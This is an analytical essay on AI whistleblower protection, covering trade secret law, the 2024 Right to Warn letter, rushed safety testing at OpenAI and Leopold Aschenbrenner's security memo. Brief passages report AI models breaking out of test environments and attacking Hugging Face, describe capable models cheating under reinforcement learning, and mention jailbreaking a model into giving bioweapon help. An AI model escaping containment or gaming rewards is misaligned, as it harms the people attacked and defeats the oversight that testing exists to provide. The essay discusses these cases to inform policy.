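# Whether Broad Protection for AI Safety Disclosures Conflicts with Security and Information Hazards

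## What is protected, what is secret and where they are said to conflict

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing. In the United States, most of these laws cover reports of illegal acts, but much of what worries people inside AI companies is legal. Since 2024, employees, lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed protecting a wider range of safety disclosures. A safety disclosure is the sharing of non-public information about a danger from an AI system, or from how a company builds, tests, secures or uses it. Critics fear that broad protection would release hazardous technical details, weaken the security of AI models or reward people who leak to competitors. Defenders reply that secrecy mostly shields companies from accountability.

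A case from 2024 shows the kind of disclosure at issue. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models for severe dangers, such as teaching users to build biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, whose account the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May 2024 launch date. The three people withheld their names because they feared retaliation. The tests took one week. A member of OpenAI's testing team confirmed this and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week had been enough. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

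The promise to the White House was voluntary, and no statute set how long such a test had to last. Shortening it was a legal but risky practice, meaning conduct that may endanger the public but violates no existing law. Later reporting suggests it was not a single lapse. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days.

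If OpenAI had identified and fired one of the three, a "broad" whistleblower law might or might not have helped that person, depending on what its drafters meant by "broad".

### Three meanings of "broad"

A law can be broad in the subjects it covers. California's general whistleblower statute matters most for AI, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, the statute covers only reports that someone has violated a law or regulation. Illinois also protects employees who disclose, in good faith, an activity that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", whether or not it is illegal. Federal civil servants have similar protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On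 Its First Try*, point out that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet the "substantial and specific danger" standard. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, nevertheless expect the standard to exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. Even a report about the one-week test of GPT-4o might not qualify, because OpenAI's own staff expected the model to pass, though many of them were dismayed.

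The breadth of protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. An employee might tell a manager, a lawyer, a government office, a journalist or the public, and a statute can protect some of these disclosures but not others. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect people who report dangers to government officials or inside the company. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted freedom to warn the public as well.

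Another question is how much material the employee may hand over. The people who described the GPT-4o tests gave a plain account of what had happened. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on internal emails it had read, in a story Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had written to executives that they worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Emails are stronger evidence than an anonymous account. A transcript of the tests or a piece of the company's code might be stronger still, but it would also contain more that an outsider could misuse.

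A law can be broad in one of these senses without being broad in the others, and the claimed conflict depends on which it is. A law that only adds protected subjects produces more reports, but each goes to an official who has a duty of care over it, so the remaining worry is whether that office can keep a secret. A law that adds the press as an audience, but only for plain warnings, lets the public learn that a test took a week. The alarming scenarios also require the law to protect a broad range of content, because a sentence about a testing schedule would not give anyone a company's files. LawAI's guide describes a hypothetical statute that protects every employee disclosure about advanced models, and notes that a company could then obtain a rival's most valuable files by hiring away the right person.

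### Five kinds of information

The harm that critics have in mind is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's catalogue of such hazards leaves open how they compare with the benefits of the same information, so classifying a disclosure as an information hazard is not enough to show that it should be withheld. The term is still useful for sorting what an insider might reveal.

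| What an insider might reveal | Who could misuse it | Does a warning need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about conduct, such as a shortened test or an ignored complaint | Hardly anyone, though rivals may pick up hints | Yes, the warning consists of them |
| Hazardous technical detail, such as prompts that draw weapons advice from a model, and the advice itself | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Rarely, though an expert who checks the claim may |
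| Unrepaired security weaknesses in a company's systems | Hackers and spies, until the company fixes them | That they exist and how bad they are, but not how to exploit them |
| Algorithmic secrets: unpublished methods for building or training models that would help a competitor or a foreign state catch up | Competitors and foreign states | Seldom, and then only in outline |
| Model weights: the numbers that training produces and that make up a working model | Anyone with enough computing power to run the copy | No |

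Disclosing facts about a company's conduct mainly threatens its reputation. Bostrom calls this an embarrassment hazard and notes that such damage can cost a firm billions of dollars. But he also excludes harms that are right to inflict. When the police learn where a criminal is, for example, only the criminal has reason to call it a hazard. A company that loses customers because people find out how it tested a product is arguably in the same position as the criminal.

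Disclosures about conduct can still reveal something about technology. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far stronger than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in tests. The sources gave no method that anyone could copy, but knowing that such models exist might encourage a rival. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard: merely showing that something is possible can lead others to work on it. The sources added little here, because both companies had already shown the strength of unreleased models by publishing mathematical proofs made with them.

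Hazardous technical details are the clearest case for withholding information. LawAI's guide describes a company that releases a model even though, after a little "jailbreaking" (tricking it past its safeguards), it gives a bad actor extremely effective help with making biological weapons. An employee can explain that danger without revealing the working prompts or the model's answers, which would be a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A public warning that omits them still carries some risk. If the model is already on sale, would-be attackers learn from the warning which product to try, and Bostrom counts merely drawing attention to a potent possibility as a hazard. A confidential report to an official avoids alerting attackers in this way.

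The risk of disclosing a security weakness depends on timing. Independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found bugs through which they could view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. Readers learned what the bugs allowed, but not how to exploit them. Information about such bugs is what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, because it makes an adversary stronger, but the hazard shrinks once the company fixes them. The researchers said that OpenAI had at first disregarded them. According to an automated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the company replied that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported issues.

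Algorithmic secrets are valuable to competitors, and Bostrom lists hiring away employees among the ordinary ways one firm learns from another. The secrets are also an enemy hazard if a foreign state obtains them, and AI secrets have already been stolen. A warning comes close to revealing such secrets when the training method is itself the problem. Mills's sources worried about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because capable models get better at cheating to get the reward. They could explain this without giving away a training recipe, since the general technique is public.

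A person can warn that a model is dangerous without having a copy of its weights, but checking the warning may require more access. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that outsiders sometimes need "deep access" to databases or weights to judge the risk a model poses. This supports giving inspectors access, but it gives an employee no reason to take the weights out of the company.

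The same difference between warning and checking appears throughout the table. A newspaper reader can use a one-line warning, but an investigator who has to decide whether it is true needs logs, transcripts and dates. How much content a disclosure needs therefore depends on who receives it, so a drafter who chooses the audience also partly decides the content.

### Contracts and trade secrets

US law restrains an employee in two ways, and neither turns on whether the information is hazardous.

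Contract is the more familiar one. Technology companies routinely have employees sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid sharing confidential information outside the firm, and some add a promise not to disparage the company. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to accept both or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even if they relied only on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions.

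The law that had made them possible did not change. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A judge might well refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee cannot know this in advance, and as Bullock and Arnold note, the threat of a lawsuit deters people even when the lawsuit would fail. The law does set some firm limits. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers, explains that a nondisclosure agreement cannot stop anyone from reporting unlawful activity to the government. It also cites *McLaren Macomb*, in which the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital whose severance agreements restricted employees' right to discuss their working conditions. Neither limit does much to protect the person who knows about the one-week test,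 because the test was lawful and a risk to the public is not obviously a working condition.

Trade secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights and algorithmic secrets easily meet this definition, but it covers much more. Hattingh's list for AI companies includes training data, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. The fact that a company has achieved some capability can also qualify, as can a testing procedure that a rival could rebuild from its basic premise.

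A company might argue that the length of a test is a trade secret because it shows competitors how fast the company can bring a model to market. The argument looks weak, but often nobody knows whether such a claim is valid until a court decides it, and meanwhile the employee faces the cost of a defence. This risk has grown, as attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe companies turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees.

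The criminal provisions on trade secrets fit an engineer who sells training methods to a rival far better than one who tells a reporter about a rushed test. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, but the prosecutor must show that the accused intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and either intended to injure the owner or knew the theft would do so. The maximum rises to 15 years for someone who intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government.

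### Why the existing immunity does not help

Congress has made one exception for people who report wrongdoing. Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed it in *Immunity from liability for confidential disclosure of a trade secret*, an amendment that became law in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act and is now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It frees individuals, including contractors and consultants, from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law for certain confidential disclosures. Employers must give notice of it in any agreement that governs confidential information, and they cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee who never received that notice.

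Take the employee who knows about the one-week test, and assume that the company calls the testing schedule a trade secret.

1. If the employee phones a newspaper, the immunity is gone at once. It covers disclosure "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. Journalists are not on the list.

2. If the employee goes quietly to an official instead, the disclosure must serve to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". OpenAI's promise was voluntary, so it is hard to name the law. The word "suspected" leaves a little room, because the employee does not have to prove anything. Bullock and Arnold work through a stronger case, in which a company releases a model that its evaluators think could carry out devastating cyberattacks and misrepresents the test results in public. They think that a prosecutor might make some charge stick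 after a disaster, given how broad certain criminal laws are, but they call the illegality highly uncertain. The people who described the GPT-4o tests spoke of haste and made no claim of falsified results.

3. The employee might look for a legal theory to attach to the warning. The disclosure must then be "solely" for the purpose of reporting or investigating the violation, and someone who mainly wants to alert the government to a danger has an awkward time with that word. How strictly a judge would read it is difficult to predict.

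4. A separate clause covers trade secrets in court documents that a person files under seal, and there the condition about a suspected violation does not appear. But the employee needs a lawsuit to file them in. The clause on retaliation suits is for people who reported a suspected violation of law, which leads back to the same obstacle. Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the AI whistleblower statutes, mentions a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy as another possibility. It comes after the dismissal, and its success varies with the state and the judge.

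5. Suppose all of this somehow goes well. The immunity is from liability under trade secret law. It does not mention breach of contract, and it does not forbid the company to fire anyone. Nor does it excuse an otherwise unlawful act, such as breaking into files that the employee had no right to open.

An employee in California may have a better answer at the second step today than in 2024. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and comply with it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If the framework promises a certain length or depth of testing and the company cuts it short, the employee can suspect a violation, and the immunity can cover a confidential report to a state official. If the framework is vague about timing, the employee is in the same position as the three people in 2024.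 In either case, the immunity does not cover disclosure to a newspaper.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Those who defend secrecy begin with the harm a leak can do. A company cannot get back leaked weights or training methods, and neither can the public if a criminal group or a hostile government has taken them. LawAI's guide, which favours new protections, warns that an overbroad law could make dangerous capabilities easier to replicate, and that developers would have less reason to invest in research if every breakthrough soon reached their competitors. Bullock and Arnold raise the possibility that a disgruntled employee could take technical secrets to a rival and claim to be a whistleblower. Bostrom describes a military version of the risk, in which a country's research leaks to its enemies and the country ends up fighting against its own inventions. On this view, an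 employee who decides alone what is safe to publish makes an irreversible decision that affects many other people, with no one to check it.

The first argument against secrecy concerns who decides what is secret. Hattingh observes that companies have an incentive to treat information of doubtful status as a trade secret until someone challenges them, and that firms in other industries have made such claims for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences. Bostrom, who catalogues the hazards of information, also remarks that policies restricting it have often served special interests, and that "secrecy breeds corruption". Without disclosures from insiders, outsiders also have few ways to learn about a company's practices and risks. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told The Washington Post that there was no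 meaningful assurance that AI companies followed their own internal policies, and Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who built a model are often the only ones able to see its risks. An internal warning works only if someone at the company acts on it. The two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring said that no additional security protocols followed. Months later, the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

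## The Right to Warn letter of 2024: a call to protect public disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, first warned the company internally. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo later told The New York Times that Altman had claimed to agree but that nothing much changed. He resigned in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reprinted the statement Kokotajlo published once he felt free to speak. The exit paperwork gave him 60 days to sign, and he and his wife decided that the freedom to speak was worth more than the equity.

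After the agreements became public in May 2024, OpenAI began to release people from them, though unevenly. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email lifting the ban on disparagement. He noticed that he still could not reveal that the ban had existed, so he had to write back for permission to mention it. OpenAI told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves it in place.

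Even a full release from the ban on disparagement had a limited effect. Beth Barnes, another former employee, pointed out that such a ban matters only for criticism based on public information, because ordinary confidentiality agreements already forbid criticism based on what an employee saw at work. OpenAI's apology therefore gave someone who knew about the one-week test of GPT-4o no new freedom to describe it.

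On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter calling for protection of public disclosure. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. It also argued that, until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. The signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. The only current employee to sign by name, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had nothing to warn about at the time and signed to support the general right.

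### What each principle would let an employee reveal

The signatories asked companies for four promises and did not draft a statute. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles show the direction laws and company policies should take, and described the type of information each principle was meant to cover.

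| Principle | Who could hear the concern | What the employee could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism, and no loss of vested equity for it | Anyone | Public facts and personal opinions |
| An anonymous reporting process | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Any confidential information related to the concern |
| A culture of open criticism | The same bodies, and the public | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
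| No retaliation for public disclosure as a last resort | The public | Any confidential information related to the concern |

Saunders gives OpenAI's exit agreements as his example of what the ban on gagging clauses should prevent. He illustrates the reporting process with an invented company, AICorp. In the good version, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. In the bad version, a phone line leads to a single board member, who can work out who is calling and may want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. Saunders also hoped that the independent organisation would filter employees' concerns and have enough standing to tell the public that it had received several serious ones about an issue, without giving the details.

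The open-criticism principle matters most for disclosures that companies find awkward but nobody can misuse. Saunders notes that "confidential information" can mean everything non-public about a company. Under that definition, an employee cannot tell outsiders that managers openly say at work that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions, even though this reveals nothing about how the technology works. The one-week test is also awkward for the company but impossible to misuse. In Saunders's example of good practice, AICorp encourages its staff once a month to post about the progress of their safety work, "warts and all". The practice becomes bad if the company quietly reprimands those who post anything negative, or if an employee uses the occasion to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she builds.

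How much information this principle would let employees disclose depends on the meaning of "trade secret". Saunders defines the excluded material as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. The legal definition is much wider. The signatories wrote only that trade secrets and other intellectual property interests should be "appropriately protected", so a company that applied the legal definition could prohibit most of the disclosures it had promised to allow.

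The last-resort principle drops the exclusion. Saunders says it covers all confidential information related to a concern, and he counts trade secrets as confidential. Instead, he requires that other processes must have failed and that the employee should not release confidential information unnecessarily. In his good example, AICorp allows itself 30 days to say how it will address a report. Eve waits, hears nothing and talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential material as possible. In his bad example, she ignores a working process and posts a rant that contains intellectual property.

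A public warning rarely needs trade secrets, but Saunders would still protect employees who release them, because that protection gives employees leverage. Companies have an incentive to design reporting processes, and to draw the boundaries of confidentiality, in ways that keep everything quiet. If employees can fall back on public disclosure, companies have a reason to build a process that works, and if they do, he writes, nobody should ever need the fallback. The protection would also help an employee whose company calls every embarrassing fact a trade secret.

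The wording does not always make public disclosure a last resort, though. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process "once" one exists, but kept the freedom to go to the public until then. Under those terms, an employee whose company had not built one by June 2024 could have gone straight to a newspaper.

### Achiam's objection

The sharpest reply came from Joshua Achiam at OpenAI, who told the signatories, in posts quoted by Zvi, that they were making a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he argued that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous", and that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose it "at will, based on their own judgement". He called this "obviously crazy" and thought a narrow protection for discussing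 risk without confidential material would have been enough.

Achiam is right about the danger of disclosing hazardous technical detail, such as working prompts that draw weapons advice from a model, but not about plain facts of conduct. The last-resort condition doesn't reduce this danger because it controls only when an employee may publish. If a board ignores a report for 30 days, the prompts are just as dangerous afterward. Only the request to avoid unnecessary releases addresses content, and the employee decides how to apply it.

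The open-criticism principle has a similar weakness, which Achiam did not mention. It excludes intellectual property, which Saunders defines as material a competitor could use to copy a system. A jailbreaking prompt or an unrepaired security bug would not help anyone copy a model, so under his definition an employee could arguably publish either without waiting for other processes to fail. The exclusion protects the company's commercial position but relies on the employee's judgment to protect the public. A drafter could fix both principles by explicitly excluding hazardous technical detail and sending it only to people equipped to handle it.

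Achiam's complaint about individual judgement is partly exaggerated. Zvi, who also thought the last-resort principle went too far, wrote that it was "not at all carte blanche". But Saunders's wording is loose enough to cover an employee without good grounds. He defines a risk-related concern as any argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, and he would protect an employee who goes public "claiming the process has failed".

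Whistleblower statutes commonly fill this gap with a test of reasonable belief. The employee need not be right, but someone with similar knowledge and experience must have been able to believe the same thing. A court, not the employee, then decides who deserves protection. This only partly answers Achiam, because the court rules after publication and cannot recall what is already out. The test also has to cover the risk of the disclosure itself, since an engineer may be right that a model is unsafe but badly wrong that the attached files are harmless. A careful law would require reasonable grounds for both beliefs.

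Zvi wanted a stricter standard, under which an employee who discloses "had better be right". That would discourage careless leaks but also honest employees with good but incomplete evidence, which is usually all an insider has.

A deadline makes it easier to decide whether a process has failed, and European law sets such deadlines. Saunders's 30-day limit works well when a company stays silent, but less well when the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the risk and accepts it. When two OpenAI employees complained to executives about poor monitoring, the executives answered that the tests had to move quickly. The letter leaves open whether a process has failed when it produces a prompt but unwelcome answer, and this is likely to be the common case.

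### Would companies tell their safety staff less?

Achiam also argued that a right to disclose confidential information would damage trust. AI companies, he wrote, had long let their staff talk in public about the chance of catastrophe, with their leaders' support and despite considerable commercial pressure. In return, staff observed one red line, which was not to share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to cross it, their colleagues would stop confiding in them: "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings". Safety researchers, the people best able to notice a danger, would then know less about it.

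Amanda Askell of Anthropic responded by describing how colleagues had invited Askell to raise ethical concerns in discussions of product launches. They knew this might delay or stop a launch, but they trusted Askell to be reasonable. This shows that a company can welcome objections, but Askell was describing objections raised internally. Colleagues might be less open with someone who could later take those concerns to a newspaper.

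Barnes's account gives Achiam some support. As far as Barnes could recall, fear of losing money had never influenced Barnes's decisions. The signed agreement probably still had some effect, because Barnes wanted to be known as someone who keeps agreements and whom AI companies can therefore trust with confidential information. Barnes also listed informal ways a company can punish critics, such as becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for their colleagues. So trust does help people get access, as Achiam said, but the company decides what it requires in return and can require more for reasons that have nothing to do with secrets. Zvi doubted that there had ever been only one red line, and OpenAI's exit agreements support that doubt.

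Achiam also assumes that a company could protect itself by shutting out its safety team. The signatories wanted the promises to cover every current and former employee, including the product staff who would be holding the meetings. Managers might still guess that safety researchers are the most likely to speak out, but excluding them would make it harder for a company to keep a promise to test its models, since it needs people to run the tests. These points don't refute the objection, which rests on a plausible account of how colleagues behave, with a few personal reports on either side. It is a stronger objection to public disclosure than to confidential reports to an official who keeps the secret.

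Zvi proposed limiting the damage by separating three penalties that the letter treats together: dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit for damages. He reasoned that a company can hardly keep confiding in someone who has published its secrets, and that no promise to do so is credible. But it could at least refrain from suing or blacklisting that person. Former employees, who made up eight of the 13 signatories, would then have much less to fear, since this would remove most of the threat to them. Current employees would still have to give up their jobs to speak.

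### Rivals, money and grudges

Protection might also attract people with worse motives. In LawAI's extreme hypothetical, a company hires a rival's employee to get the rival's files. The signatories did not ask for protection in such a case, since their principles cover disclosure to a board, a regulator, an independent organisation or the public, but not to a competitor. Saunders also lists as an abuse an employee putting intellectual property unrelated to any concern into a whistleblower form, hoping that it will leak.

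These limits do not prevent every disclosure that helps competitors. Suppose a training method really is dangerous, the company ignores the reports, and an employee publishes the method. The last-resort principle covers the disclosure because the information is related to the concern, yet competitors can read it too. The objection about rivals therefore still holds for algorithmic secrets. A test of motive would not resolve it, because competitors gain just as much when the employee is honest.

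A test of motive would do little good in other cases either. An employee who resents a manager can still report a real danger. Requiring pure motives would mainly give the company's lawyers grounds to contest a disclosure, as the word "solely" already does in the federal trade secret immunity. Saunders's requirement that the information relate to a risk excludes disclosures that only air a grudge, such as Eve's posts about her manager, without an inquiry into motive.

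Of the three worries, the one about money is the weakest when the disclosed conduct is lawful. The New York City Council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay, the Associated Press reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). But companies pay these fines for breaking the law, so an employee who reveals a legal but risky practice would receive nothing.

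OpenAI responded to the letter in June 2024 by saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its later position is clearer in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which lists both breaches of the company's AI safety policies and leaks to the media as violations. The company also treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", so whether it treats an employee who does this as a whistleblower or a thief can change when the law changes.

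### Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

Achiam had said that employees could warn the public well enough without confidential material. This claim got something like a test on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI far more capable than people. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

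Coxon described attitudes more than events. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race to get there first. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure would force it to cut corners later. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

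*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a reporter at Puck News who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle at all, because he had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. In Saunders's scheme, his posts were mostly personal opinion, which the promise not to ban criticism is enough to protect. Achiam's red line would also have allowed them.

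They still had an effect, largely because other insiders backed them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another researcher at the company, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned. Izaguirre reported that within days, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

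It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, but he probably added to pressure that already existed. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with bringing three senators of both parties together behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. But that article appeared four days after his posts, and senators seldom agree on a bill from scratch that quickly. The public already knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development, and two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had come out in favour of slowing down.

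Coxon's posts and the replies showed outsiders that senior people at Anthropic fear their own technology, but not that the fear is justified. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events "are not measurements". Nobody could check the charge that the companies act irresponsibly either, because Coxon named no test, date or decision for an investigator to ask about. As a result, the response was also general, with executives endorsing a slowdown but nobody able to correct a particular lapse.

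Forlini wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders who had disregarded warning signs, and thought such detail might already have brought change. Most of this is evidence of conduct, which would need some redaction but need not include training methods or code. However, an employee under an ordinary confidentiality agreement could not publish it. Achiam's narrow protection would not have changed that, but the open-criticism principle would have, provided the company did not stretch the meaning of "trade secret". Coxon's case is therefore evidence against Achiam's claim that warnings without confidential material are enough, at least when the aim is to get a particular practice examined.

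Coxon came closer to a checkable statement when he testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo testified under subpoena that OpenAI had taken days to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. Neither statement would help a hacker or a competitor much. But to find out how carefully a company checks its code, the council would need review records or a witness who could describe particular failures.

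The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The federal trade secret immunity allows confidential disclosure to the council, but it might not protect an employee who brought the review records there, because checking code carelessly is not in itself illegal.

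## Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and the record of stolen AI secrets

Employees of AI companies sometimes want to disclose that security is weak, although critics fear that employee disclosures will weaken it. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on ways to control future AI systems, wrote an internal memo about the company's security. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought it "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. A few colleagues and members of the leadership read the memo, and most of them called it helpful. Some weeks later the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

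By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, and the leadership was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024.

### The document he shared

OpenAI told its staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he describes as normal practice at OpenAI at the time. Before sharing it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still contained a link to internal slides, which the researchers could not open.

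When Aschenbrenner asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because the company had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reported that he denied the document contained sensitive information.

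If Aschenbrenner describes the document accurately, a competitor could have learned from it roughly when OpenAI expected AGI, but it contained nothing useful to a hacker. OpenAI's complaint still had some basis, since trade secret law can cover a company's plans. Aschenbrenner decided for himself what to remove, OpenAI disagreed months later, and no neutral person ever compared their views.

The two sides also disagree about the memo. Aschenbrenner says the people who fired him told him that he was being dismissed, rather than warned again, because he had already received a warning over the memo. He says they also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document and had discussed AI policy with outsiders in a way the company disliked. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this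 did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report. His account is far more detailed, but he has an obvious interest in it. The company's denial is too brief to test, so it is hard to say how much the memo contributed to his dismissal.

Even on OpenAI's version of events, the law gave Aschenbrenner little protection for the memo. The memo never left the company, and board members are entitled to know about the company's security. But poor security is not necessarily illegal, so California's general whistleblower statute might not have covered a report about it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology.

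### Who hears about a weakness first

The memo could improve security only if it reached someone able to order repairs, as the board was. If Aschenbrenner had posted it online in 2023, foreign intelligence services would have read it on the same day as OpenAI's engineers. The damage would have depended on how detailed the memo was. Spies who read that a company's security is poor learn that it is worth attacking, and a description of where the weights are stored and who can reach them helps them plan the attack.

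The incident that prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board shows the opposite danger, that a company tells too few people. He did not name it in the interview, but The New York Times identified it in July 2024 as an intrusion from early 2023. A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

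The newspaper learned this from two people who spoke anonymously. They said the executives had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. Neither reason concerns an unrepaired weakness. Because the executives kept quiet, nobody with the FBI's resources could check whether the hacker really was a private individual. A confidential report to the government would have allowed that check without alerting other attackers.

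The published story gave attackers little help, since it came out more than a year after the intrusion and did not explain how the hacker got in. A spy might have noted that OpenAI's researchers discussed new methods in an internal forum, but knowing this about any technology company would help only a little. Fortune (2024) also described a flaw in one of OpenAI's apps, but the company had already patched it by encrypting users' conversations.

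Aschenbrenner's public warnings were general. He told Patel that managers called security their top priority but did not prioritise it when basic measures required money or trade-offs. He turned down OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it would have required him to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Two months after his dismissal, he published a long essay on the future of AI, which went viral and, according to Fortune (2025), later became the investment thesis for his hedge fund. In it he called for AI companies to guard their weights and methods far more strictly against China. He could argue publicly for secrecy without revealing secrets, but readers had to trust his judgement about defences they could not inspect.

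### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

His memo dealt with two kinds of secrets, which companies have to protect in different ways. Model weights are a very large file. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which would take almost two days to send at 100 megabits per second. A company can keep such a file on a few servers, limit how fast data leaves them and watch for unusual transfers. A thief has to copy the file or physically remove a device that holds it.

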